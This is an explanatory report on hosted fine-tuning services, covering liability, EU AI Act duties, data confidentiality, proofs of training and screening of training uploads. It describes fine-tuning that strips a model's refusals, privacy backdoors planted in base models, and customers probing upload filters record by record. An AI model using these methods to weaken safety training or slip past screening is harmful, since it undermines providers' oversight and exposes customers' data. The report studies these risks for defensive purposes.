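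Responsibility does not always fall on the party best able to find a problem. Under Anthropic's terms, customers must judge whether the model's outputs suit their purposes. A retailer can do that for emails about returns, but it is unlikely to have a collection of malware requests or staff who know how to grade the answers. OpenAI's 13-category test covers requests of this kind. A small customer without such a test may also take on a large financial risk. Anthropic's terms generally limit each side's liability to the fees from the previous 12 months, but the limit does not apply to the duty to cover third-party claims, so a customer that had spent $500 could owe far more.

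Providers that let customers download models need terms that still apply after the download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the weights the company releases and any modified version of them. Users are responsible for anyone they allow to use the model through their own products. They also may not "attempt to circumvent, disable, or remove" the model's safety measures in order to do something the policy prohibits. A malicious customer who trains away refusals to write malware clearly breaks this rule. A retailer that accidentally weakens the same refusals by fine-tuning on returns emails probably doesn't, because it didn't attempt to remove them, though the two models might be equally likely to write malware when asked.

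### What a developer must trust the host to enforce

Developers set rules for the use of their models, but when another company hosts a model, they need that company's help to enforce them. Klyman reports that developers' contracts with cloud companies often restrict use, but says it is unclear how far these private agreements change the developers' public policies. Even on their own platforms, developers disclosed little about enforcement. In a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, all published their rules, three explained how they enforced them, and two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

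On Bedrock, the seller depends on the model. Anthropic sells its own models there, so the customer has a contract with Anthropic as well as with Amazon, and Anthropic can suspend a customer who breaks its usage policy. AWS itself sells the Qwen models, and the licences from Alibaba, which developed them, apply as additional terms.

Amazon is better placed than the developer to see misuse. AWS says its automated detection may look for breaches of the developers' rules as well as its own. For certain models, AWS keeps some or all prompts and answers for up to 30 days and does not share them with the developers. Amazon carries out any human review of flagged traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic may therefore have the right to suspend a customer but rely on Amazon to learn that there is a reason to. Amazon could warn Anthropic without sharing the text, but AWS does not promise this in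 its documentation.

On Tinker, there is a wider gap between who holds rights over a model and who can see how customers train it. The terms for a third-party model are an agreement between the customer and the developer, and Thinking Machines Lab says it is not a party to them. The developer may never have dealt with the customer and cannot see its training jobs, while Thinking Machines can see the jobs but takes no responsibility for the agreement. Thinking Machines does have its own acceptable use policy, so a developer gets some protection where the two sets of rules overlap and Thinking Machines decides to act.

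A developer can avoid relying on hosts by forbidding hosting. Klyman gives the example of Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute, whose licence did not allow users to offer it through an API, as hosted services do. A developer can also choose a licence with no restrictions on use, such as Apache 2.0, which leaves the host nothing to enforce on the developer's behalf. For open-weight models whose licences do restrict use, Klyman doubted that there would be much meaningful enforcement. At the time of his analysis, nobody had tested whether one well-known family of these licences could be legally enforced, and few people had the job of enforcing them.

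| Party | What it assumes | Who could break the assumption | What then follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The upload contains few or no harmful records | A careless or malicious customer | The tuned model may comply with harmful requests, and the provider may be serving it |
| Provider | The account details identify the real customer | A malicious customer | Suspension closes an account, but the person can try to open another |
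| Host of another company's model | The base model's safety training is sound | The model developer | Every job starts from a weaker model, and the host may lack the data to repair it |
| Model developer | The host will look for breaches of the developer's rules and report them | The host | The developer keeps its contractual rights but may never learn that it should use them |
| Model developer | Users will follow the rules after downloading the weights | The customer, or anyone who receives a copy | No one can withdraw the copy, which leaves legal action |
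| Customer | Ordinary training data will leave the model's refusals intact | No one need do anything wrong, since ordinary training can weaken them | The customer may be responsible for harmful answers it had no reason to expect |

### When modifying a model brings duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act defines a "provider" as a company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. This definition fits a model developer better than a company that runs a fine-tuning service. For example, a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is still the provider under the Act.

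Fine-tuning can make someone else a provider in this sense, but the Act doesn't say when. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original model.

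Some companies will not know or be able to estimate how much compute training the original model took. For them, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of a fixed threshold. The threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training. The limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a third of 10²⁵) if the original model counts as having systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (a third of 10²³) for other general-purpose models.

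Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than these limits. The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Tuning doesn't change the size of the original model, so the two training runs can be compared roughly by how much data each processes. Suppose the developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and the retailer trains it for three epochs on 100 emails of 500 tokens each, or 150,000 tokens in total. To reach a third of the original compute, the retailer would have to process about 3.3 trillion tokens, which is 22 million times as many.

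A company that does cross the threshold must document its modification, though not the whole model, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then also notify the Commission, assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

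The compute threshold is a poor guide to changes in safety, since fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo most of GPT-3.5's refusals. The guidelines partly allow for such cases by calling the compute figure "indicative" and making the change in the model the test. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, also reads them as requiring a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more rigidly: companies become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. It adds that most fine-tuning will not bring provider duties.

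Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, use changes in behaviour rather than compute to decide whether a modified model counts as new. They wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, but it does not necessarily represent the Commission's position. Judging behaviour would fit the evidence on harmful fine-tuning better, but someone would have to test the tuned models. A company can often estimate its compute from its own records.

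The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office, in a newer set of answers, also considers who has operational control of the resulting system.

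In a hosted job, it isn't obvious who has modified the model, because the customer chooses the data but the host's machines change the weights. For fine-tuning through an API, the European Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor. By that measure, OpenAI would probably count as having modified its own model when it ran the retailer's job. A Tinker customer who downloads the tuned weights looks more like the modifier. Amazon falls in between when it tunes a Qwen model, because it controls the machines but neither developed the model nor chose the data.

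If a job stays below the threshold, the customer will normally not become a provider under the Act, and the original developer's duties continue. For models with systemic risk, the Commission says that companies whose modifications exceed the threshold take on duties partly because the original developer could not reasonably foresee the change in risk. This seems to imply that a developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including ordinary fine-tuning. A developer whose model runs on another company's platform would then have to assess the risks of training jobs whose data it may never see.

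## What the customer takes on trust

The retailer's emails contain shoppers' names, addresses and complaints. When the retailer uploads them, it trusts the provider to keep them confidential and not to train other models on them. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the base model, that the provider runs the job as ordered, and that the tuned model will not change later without notice. The retailer can test a little of this itself. It relies on contracts, audits and account settings for the rest, though some newer technical methods could let it check more.

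### Keeping the data confidential

AWS's *Encryption of custom models* says that Amazon Bedrock uses the training file only for the fine-tuning job and doesn't store it afterward. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* explains that the tuned model is kept in storage that Amazon controls. The model may repeat some of the training data in its answers, so AWS advises customers who can't risk this to remove confidential information before training. If a retailer left shoppers' addresses in the file, its support desk could give one shopper's address to another, even if nobody at Amazon had opened the file. To prevent this, the retailer would have to delete the model, clean the file and train again.

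OpenAI keeps training files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, though the customer can set an expiry date for a file. Some customers have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. As of November 2026, this arrangement did not cover uploaded files or fine-tuning jobs.

Thinking Machines Lab limits access to confidential datasets to employees and contractors who need it. On written request, it will return or destroy the data, except for routine backups, and certify the destruction. The retailer could show that certificate to a regulator but would still be relying on the lab's word.

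An outside auditor provides more independent evidence. OpenAI says it has completed a SOC 2 audit, a standard examination of a company's security and confidentiality controls. The audit covers how the company generally operates, so the retailer can't use it to find out whether an OpenAI employee looked at its file.

A customer that encrypts its tuned model with its own key can log Bedrock's requests to use that key and can withdraw Bedrock's access. The log comes from a service that Amazon also runs, and it shows when Bedrock made each request but not what happened to the model after decryption.

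### Screening data that nobody is supposed to read

Checking an uploaded file requires reading it, but the customer may have uploaded it on the understanding that nobody would read it. Providers usually resolve this by letting software read the data while restricting what staff can see and what the company keeps.

Microsoft screens the data before training and tests the tuned model afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, both checks run in private workspaces dedicated to the customer, in the same geography as the customer's service. Microsoft doesn't store training data for these evaluations and keeps only the final verdict on whether the model is deployable. If the data fails the screening, the customer receives a list of harm categories and pays nothing.

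This protects the data well if Microsoft follows its description, but it makes mistakes harder to investigate. The sample error message lists categories such as violence without identifying the records responsible. A retailer with 5,000 emails would have to guess which ones caused the failure. If the retailer disputed the result, Microsoft would have no evaluation copy to examine, and the retailer might have to share the data it wanted to keep private.

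Once the model is in use, Microsoft reviews samples of suspicious prompts and answers, using software by default and people when necessary. The human reviewers can see only those that the system has flagged or that form part of a potentially abusive pattern. They need a manager's approval for access, and if the model is deployed in the European Economic Area, they must be located there too.

Some customers can get permission to turn off this storage and human review. They can then check that the "ContentLogging" setting in their account is "false". That value is Microsoft's own report, so customers still have to trust that it is accurate. Microsoft warned in July 2025 that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review, so the extra confidentiality may reduce safety.

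Amazon has a stricter default policy, which it calls "zero operator access", but makes exceptions. As of November 2026, AWS kept flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated checks. It kept all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the models with human review, for the same period. Some eligible customers were exempt from retention for the Claude models until 31 December 2026. For any model, AWS may also store and review images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and may report them to the authorities.

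Customers have to agree to the human review before using these Claude models. AWS's *Data retention* explains that a customer can set its account to retain no data, and Bedrock then blocks any model that requires retention. A company can therefore enforce a no-review policy across all its teams, but it loses access to those models.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a proposed system for monitoring use over longer periods without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, under a planned option, on OpenAI's, with only the customer holding the encryption keys. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI an alert with a category and severity. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the content to appeal. Images flagged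 as possible child sexual abuse remain an exception.

None of this automatically applies to training data. OpenAI lists files and fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for both Private Safety Processing and Zero Data Retention. The published rules compare as follows.

| Provider and date of rules | Training data | Prompts and answers | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Files and jobs kept until deleted; abuse-monitoring logs usually up to 30 days | Abuse-monitoring logs usually up to 30 days; approved customers can have content excluded | Images flagged as possible child abuse, even under Zero Data Retention |
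| Microsoft, October 2025 | Stored in the customer's account until deleted; safety evaluations keep only a verdict | Samples may be stored when monitoring detects possible abuse | Flagged prompts and answers, unless Microsoft has approved an exemption |
| Amazon, September to November 2026 | Bedrock stores none after the job | Depends on the model; up to 30 days where abuse detection requires it | Flagged traffic for two Claude models, and apparent child abuse images |
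| Thinking Machines Lab, January 2026 | Kept as long as the service or the law requires | Same rule | Allowed for all customer content, including datasets |

Thinking Machines has the broadest stated right to read training files. Microsoft's and Amazon's rules on human review refer to prompts and answers, so those rules alone don't guarantee that staff will never see a training file.

The rules can also change quickly. In April 2026, AWS still told customers in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that no humans had access to their inputs and outputs. By June, AWS offered a setting that let it share this data with model developers, and required that setting for certain models. By October, AWS described the setting as a legacy option under which it shared nothing, and had introduced review by its own staff instead.

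### Training inside an enclave

Encrypting stored files doesn't protect them during ordinary training, which needs readable data in memory. A hardware-protected enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is meant to protect data while it is being used. The processor isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the software the host uses to run the machine.

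*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). The system starts a virtual machine, and the hardware encrypts its memory with keys that the host never has. The GPUs start in a matching protected mode, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them. The hardware then produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. A customer can compare this measurement with the one it expects, a step known as attestation, before sending the key that decrypts its training data.

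Protection slows training moderately. Asad and Grunseid ran the same training jobs with and without it on a machine with eight GPUs. Training was 13% slower with protection for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% slower for a model of about 43 billion parameters with a different design. With a lower-precision number format, the slowdown for the first model rose to 24%. Nearly all of the slowdown came from encrypting data exchanged between GPUs, so a small LoRA job on one GPU should avoid much of it.

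The slowdown in serving the tuned model is smaller if the operator configures the software well. Asad and Grunseid measured about 1% to 3%, compared with 30% to 40% for some standard configurations. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found a slowdown of 4% to 8% on an older generation of Nvidia GPUs.

These results suggest that enclaves add little overhead, but Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantee holds and didn't test it. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They used one machine and didn't measure the time needed for attestation or startup. Training across several machines would be harder because the protected mode blocks a fast method of moving data directly between GPUs and the network.

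An enclave could ease the conflict over screening if the provider ran its moderation classifier inside, next to the training program, and let only the verdict out. The provider would know that the check had run, but its staff couldn't read the customer's file. To be sure of that privacy, the customer would have to inspect the code or trust someone who had, because the measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is well written. Both sides would also have to trust the chip makers.

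Attestation also provides little evidence about the data, which arrives after the software has started. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) argues that enclaves alone cannot settle disputes about which data a provider used or whether the training followed the agreed rules. A program inside the enclave could record a fingerprint of every file it read, but someone would have to build that in.

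### Using the data to train other models

All four companies promise not to train their general models on a customer's fine-tuning data without permission. OpenAI has applied this rule to its API since 1 March 2023. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* extends the promise to models from other companies. AWS also rules out training on usage information such as timestamps and account identifiers, but Thinking Machines Lab may use such information to improve its products.

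A customer has almost no way to detect a breach. If the retailer suspects that a new model was trained on its emails, it could ask the model to complete some of them. But the model could fail even if it had been trained on them, or it could guess a standard apology it had never seen. Researchers have developed more careful tests, called membership inference, to establish whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Akgül and colleagues cite work showing that these tests can't reliably confirm or rule this out, particularly for large models.

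The retailer still has some reason to believe the provider's promise. A provider that broke it would risk lawsuits and the loss of its business customers, and an employee could expose the breach. The retailer has little other basis for trusting the provider.

### Proving that the job ran as ordered

If the tuned model answers emails held back from training better than the base model did, some relevant training has probably happened. The retailer still can't tell whether the provider ran the three epochs the retailer ordered or only two, or whether it added safety examples of its own. Such differences can matter because training settings affect a tuned model's safety as well as its answers.

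A Tinker customer who downloads the weights could repeat part of the run elsewhere and compare the results. The match might be only approximate, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different GPUs. Customers can't make this comparison if the provider doesn't release the weights.

A more general answer from cryptography is the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The provider would use one to prove to the retailer that it had carried out the training, while keeping the developer's weights secret.

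In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system for proving that LoRA fine-tuning was done correctly. The provider first publishes commitments to the weights, the data and the intermediate results. Others can't read the committed values, and the provider can't change them later. The provider then proves that it correctly calculated the model's output, the gradient and the update to the adapter.

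Most of this work consists of multiplying grids of numbers. To check a claimed product C = AB, the method turns each grid into a polynomial that matches it at every entry but also has values in between. The verifier chooses random points u and v, and the provider must show that

C̃(u, v) = Σ_w Ã(u, w) · B̃(w, v),

where the tildes mark the polynomials and the sum runs over the columns of A. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at a random point with a probability of at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the verifier can choose from. With a large enough |F|, a false claim has almost no chance of passing. A short exchange proves the sum, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the multiplication. For operations that don't reduce to addition and multiplication, the provider proves that its results appear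 in a table of correct answers.

Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. Liao and colleagues tested models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, training on one record at a time. For each step, the proof took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds.

Suppose the retailer trains for three epochs on 100 emails, one at a time, and every step takes the same amount of time. The proofs and commitments would take about 23 hours for the smallest model and nearly three days for the slowest of the 13-billion-parameter models, which are far smaller than Tinker's largest models.

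Akgül and colleagues report much lower overhead. Their system first commits to a list of the data sources, licences and processing steps. It then proves which batches the provider selected and how each one changed the adapter, and finally combines the proofs for all the steps into one. They claim that each step takes 17 to 31 seconds, and that the final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to verify. The approximations needed for the proofs made the model slightly worse at predicting text. These figures need independent confirmation, especially as the paper is uneven, with long passages on Wi-Fi sensing and handwriting recognition that have little to do with the method.

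Even a perfect proof would cover only the calculation. The provider could run the job exactly as ordered and still keep a copy of the emails. A valid proof also would not mean the tuned model is safe, because a job that trained on insecure code would pass if the provider had calculated every update correctly.

### Whether the base model can be trusted

A proof of training can also be accurate but start from the wrong model, if someone altered the base model before the provider committed to it.

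Such alterations can threaten the confidentiality of the customer's data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that an attacker who tampers with a model's weights can later reconstruct individual records that someone else used to fine-tune it. A separate paper with the same main title, by Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), found that an attacker can identify which records were in the fine-tuning data at a much higher rate if the model has been altered. Their experiments included large language models, and the attacker needed no access to the tuned weights. *PreCurious* (2024) reports increased leakage even with methods that, like LoRA, train only a small number of parameters.

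A member of the public who had altered the base model might therefore learn about the retailer's training data through its support desk. The risk is mainly with models from unfamiliar sources. A developer that also runs the fine-tuning service already receives the customer's data and would gain little from hiding a leak in its own model.

One possible defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Stronger limits usually make the model less useful, so developers often choose loose ones and hope that real attacks fall short of the theoretical worst case. Feng and Tramèr found that altered base models allow much more effective attacks, and concluded that loose limits are unsafe when the customer doesn't trust the model.

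Hosts do inspect some models. In early 2025, Microsoft said it scanned its most prominent ones for malware, known vulnerabilities, backdoors and signs of tampering, and marked the scanned models in its catalogue. For DeepSeek R1, a widely publicised Chinese model, it also had experts examine the code and try to provoke failures. Microsoft acknowledged that no scan can detect every malicious action, and as of June 2026 it warned that it didn't scan every model in the catalogue.

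AWS recommends that customers who import their own models use the Safetensors file format, because it stores only numbers and can't run hidden code. This doesn't prevent the privacy attacks, which work by altering those numbers. Checking for the backdoors Microsoft gives as examples, unauthorised code and network calls, wouldn't detect these attacks either. Microsoft separately analyses a model's components for tampering, which might detect them, but it hasn't shown that this analysis catches this type of alteration.

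With an open-weight model, anyone can compare a downloaded file with a fingerprint the developer publishes. This would reveal changes made after release, but not a fault the developer introduced. Customers of a hosted service usually can't make this comparison, because they never receive the host's copy of the base model.

### Changes to the tuned model after delivery

After testing its model, the retailer expects the same model to answer shoppers next month. OpenAI promises that custom models are for the customer's use alone, and Microsoft makes a similar commitment, but exclusive access doesn't guarantee that the model will stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to change or remove any feature of its services at any time without notice. The clause covers the service as a whole, but a change to the software that runs a model can alter its answers even if the weights stay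 the same.

The retailer can send the model the same test emails every week. A sudden change in the answers would be a reason to question the provider. Small changes are harder to interpret because a language model's output is often partly random. The tests would also probably miss a change in how the model responds to requests for malware.

Downloading the weights solves most of this problem, since the customer can fingerprint the file and run that exact version itself. Microsoft doesn't let customers download the models they tune through its serverless service. For models that stay with the provider, cryptographic proofs could in principle link each answer to the weights that the customer tested. Liao and colleagues cite an earlier system that produces such proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The provider would have to produce a new proof for each answer the retailer wanted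 to check.

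## Checking the upload before training

A provider can first stop a harmful job when the customer uploads the training file. Checking the file then takes few resources because training has not started, and it can spare a careless customer the wait for a model that the provider won't release. The check is limited because the provider has to predict from the file how a model will behave after training on it.

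The checks that companies describe publicly are based on the content of the records. Researchers have also developed methods that estimate how each record would change the model. These methods can catch some damaging records that look harmless, but they take more computation and still leave doubt about whether the file as a whole is safe.

### From file to verdict

The format check comes first because a program has to identify which part of a record is the answer before later steps can evaluate that answer.

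Next, the provider can compare the file with known illegal material, mainly images of child sexual abuse. It needs only a list of fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the known images, and it calculates a fingerprint for each uploaded image in the same way. Some kinds of fingerprint still match after an image is resized. A match is strong evidence and may lead to a report to the authorities. But the method finds only material that has already been catalogued, and it works poorly on text because a customer can reword it.

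A moderation classifier then scores each record for categories of harm. Microsoft lists four for its upload check: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness. A record can teach a model to write malware or phishing emails without containing any of these. Yet in experiments by Qi and colleagues, malware and fraud were among the areas where ordinary fine-tuning weakened safety most consistently.

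The provider must turn thousands of scores into one decision. At Microsoft, the job fails if the check detects harmful content above a set severity level. Customers can't change that level, and the filter settings they choose for their deployed models don't affect it.

OpenAI also checks uploads. Customers have posted the message they received when a file failed, including in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to the message, the file either has "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or "attempts to create model outputs that violate" them.

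The words "too many" imply a limit on the number or share of bad records, so a file with one bad record might still pass. The ground about model outputs is broader and could cover a file in which no single record breaks a rule but the records together would train a model to break one. Users can't tell from the message which ground applied or where the limit is.

### Scoring the prompt, the answer or both

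A check that scores only prompts will flag a record in which a shopper emails a threat to a retailer and an employee replies calmly, although the retailer's model needs to learn this kind of reply. It will also flag a harmful request paired with a refusal. Developers use such records in safety training, so the check would remove data that helps protect the model.

Scoring only the answers avoids this mistake and better fits supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce the answers. But an answer can be ambiguous without its prompt. "Yes, about twice that amount" might refer to flour or to a poison. Similarly, insecure code may not show that it was written for a class.

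The provider can instead give the classifier the whole record as one text. The customer in the OpenAI thread tested a file this way, joining all the messages in each record before sending them to OpenAI's public moderation tool. This gives the classifier the context, but a harmless answer can get a high score because of its prompt. A more exact check would test whether the answer is acceptable as a reply to its prompt, but that probably needs a larger model, which takes more compute per record.

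### What a good classifier leaves behind

If an uploaded file has 10,000 records and 100 of them are harmful, the harmful ratio p is 1%. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful records and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful records and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. If the provider drops every flagged record, 9,811 remain, and ten of them, or about 0.1%, are harmful.

In general, if the classifier catches a share r of harmful records and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the harmful ratio after filtering is

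p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The filter cut the ratio of harmful to harmless records to about a tenth of its original value, and removed 1% of the harmless records. More than half of the records it removed were harmless, even though the classifier is quite accurate, because harmless records outnumbered harmful ones by 99 to 1.

The provider can change these numbers by moving the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a record. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99% of harmful records but wrongly flags 5% of the others. One harmful record would then remain, and the customer would lose 495 good ones. The best threshold depends on the job. Losing 495 records might not matter to a customer with 10,000 similar emails, but losing even three might matter to a customer with only 60 carefully written examples.

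Dropping records lets the job continue, but the customer gets a model trained on only part of the data it uploaded. The dropped records may also be mostly about one subject. If the retailer sells kitchen knives, the classifier could remove most of the emails about knives, and the model would not learn to answer them.

To reject the whole file instead, the provider needs a limit on flagged records. With this classifier, a file of 10,000 harmless records would produce about 100 flags, so a provider with a limit of 100 would reject about half of all such files. With a limit of 150, it would accept nearly all of them and reject the file in the example, which has 189 flags. But a file with 50 harmful records would average about 145 flags and would pass more often than not.

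Even these figures hold only if the classifier's mistakes are random. A publisher training a model on crime novels might get several hundred false flags and fail the check, while a harmful but less graphic file passes.

Microsoft has combined the two approaches for images. Hassan K (2025), a customer on its support forum, posted an error showing that the service skips unusable image records up to a limit of 200 and then fails the file. It had skipped 889 records as not being images, 35 as too large, 131 for containing CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), six for faces and one for people. The customer objected that the pictures showed engineering documents and equipment and opened normally. If the service counted each record once, the content rules accounted for 138 skipped records, which is under the limit, so the file failed because of the format rules.

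### Why ten leftover records differ from the ten-example experiment

The filter in the example leaves ten harmful records, the same number that undid most of GPT-3.5's refusals. In that experiment, however, the ten records were the entire file, so every update pushed the model towards harmful answers. In the filtered file, only about one in a hundred batches of ten records would contain a harmful one.

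The proportion of harmful records in the training data strongly affects how often a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 records, mostly maths problems. They then gave it 1,000 harmful prompts and had another model judge the answers. The share of harmful answers was 2.2% with no harmful training records, 16.2% when a tenth of the records were harmful, and 57.3% when three tenths were.

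The number of harmful records matters as well as their share. When Ham and colleagues kept the harmful share at 10% but increased the file from 1,000 to 2,500 records, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.2% to 63.2%. The filtered file in the example has only ten harmful records, far fewer than any of these mixtures, and a far lower share, so they would probably do little damage. This is an extrapolation, and the other 9,801 records could still weaken the model's refusals, as ordinary data sometimes does.

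The same experiments show that filtering can work very well on openly harmful data. When 30% of the records were harmful, a filter based on Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, cut the share of harmful answers from 57.3% to 1.5%. But Ham and colleagues had trained the filter on data from the same collection as the harmful records, though they used separate subsets. A provider can't expect its customers' harmful records to match the filter's training data so closely.

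### How much to tell the customer

Honest customers need to know which records failed and why, but a malicious customer could use the same information to reword only those records.

Microsoft's published sample message names only the categories, but its customers have posted more detailed messages. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) quotes one that reports 70 violent records and has a heading for the line numbers of samples. (RAI stands for responsible AI.) With line numbers, the retailer could read the flagged emails and decide whether to remove them.

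OpenAI's message gives neither categories nor line numbers. The customer who started the forum thread *Fine tuning is almost impossible* worked around this by testing each record separately. They copied the record ten times, presumably to meet OpenAI's minimum of ten lines per file, then uploaded the copies as their own file to see whether it passed. This is tedious, but it tests every record. If a single bad record were enough to fail a file, a customer could find it faster by repeatedly halving the file, which would take about 13 uploads for 5,000 records.

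So withholding the details only delays a patient customer, whatever their motives. A provider worried about probing could disclose the line numbers and limit how many times a customer may resubmit a nearly identical file.

### Complaints about false rejections

Customers have complained on developer forums that upload checks reject acceptable data. They generally didn't publish their files, so nobody else can confirm that the data was acceptable, and people whose files passed had little reason to post. The complaints show what kinds of false rejections customers report, but not how often false rejections happen.

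Several customers screened their data with OpenAI's public moderation tool before uploading it. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer removed every record the tool flagged, and OpenAI still blocked the file. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer set the threshold at 0.001, low enough to flag records that were only slightly suspicious, and the tool flagged none. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported a similar mismatch between the moderation tool and Microsoft's check.

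One explanation is that the upload check uses different categories or a different model from the public tool. Another is that OpenAI rejected the files on its second ground, which concerns what a whole file is meant to teach. A tool that scores one record at a time can't detect that. Some customers may also be mistaken about what the public tool flagged. The one who posted the full rejection message first wrote that it had flagged none of the records, and later that it had flagged hardly any.

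Other customers said OpenAI had blocked data it had accepted before. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer reported that nearly all jobs were failing, although every record came from earlier jobs that had succeeded. The customer had also run two jobs at once on data that differed only in whether the standing instructions were labelled "system" or "developer". One job finished and the other failed, and the customer suspected a bug. If this account is right, either the check is sensitive to a label that has nothing to do with harm, or its results vary from run to run.

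Whether a file is blocked also seems to depend on the model being trained. The customer who had used the 0.001 threshold could train GPT-3.5 on the same file that OpenAI blocked for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a researcher classifying political speech reported the same change after switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini. OpenAI may have applied a stricter check to its newer models, but neither customer received an explanation.

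Ayala's complaint is different because the upload check correctly identified the content as violent. Her organisation needed violent examples to train a classifier. Microsoft had already approved changes to the content filters on the organisation's deployed models, but that approval didn't cover the upload check. The violent text in such a job would normally be in the prompts, with labels as the answers, so a check that scored only answers would probably have let the upload through.

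OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* says such mistakes happen because the company would rather catch too much than miss something harmful. That page is about text generated in a testing tool, but the same preference in an upload check would produce the complaints above.

To pass the check, a small customer may have to remove most of its training data. Another person in the thread about political speech, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, cut a file from 120 records to 15 before it passed, removing some lines by hand because they mentioned politics. The remaining 15 were fewer than a third of the 50 examples OpenAI recommends starting with.

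### Scoring records by the model's own activations

A moderation classifier is separate from the model the customer wants to tune. Another approach uses a language model's activations to decide whether a record is harmful.

Ham and colleagues start with refusals. They train a "teacher" model on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers. At one layer, they record the activations f(x) at the last token of each prompt x. They average these over the harmful prompts, do the same for the harmless ones, and subtract:

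R = mean f(harmful) − mean f(harmless).

The result, called the refusal feature, is a direction along which the model separates requests it should refuse from others. During training, Ham and colleagues also push harmful prompts towards this direction and harmless ones away from it. To check a customer's record, they measure the cosine similarity between f(x) and R, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. They drop the record if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

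This teacher caught at least 99.9% of harmful prompts in four tests, but its error rate on harmless prompts varied much more. It wrongly flagged 0.14% of prompts from a collection of news articles, 2.3% of maths problems and 23% of prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. At those rates, a provider would lose about 14, 228 or 2,270 of the 9,900 harmless records in the earlier example. A provider that had tested the filter only on news would greatly underestimate how many harmless records it would remove from a general assistant's data.

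Ham and colleagues also tested the teacher, OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard on harmful prompts from five other collections. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct. The teacher scored between 80% and 93%, and OpenAI's moderation tool between 44% and 81%. Llama Guard beat the teacher on one of the five collections.

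Once the provider has trained the teacher, checking each prompt takes only one pass through the model, with no gradients to compute. Filtering may make the customer's model less accurate, however. In one comparison, filtering alone cut the share of harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.6%, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 47.9% to 46.5%. Ham and colleagues attribute the fall to the smaller dataset and a greater risk of overfitting.

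Because the method examines only the prompt, better training wouldn't enable it to flag insecure code written in reply to an innocent request, or wrong medical advice in reply to an ordinary question.

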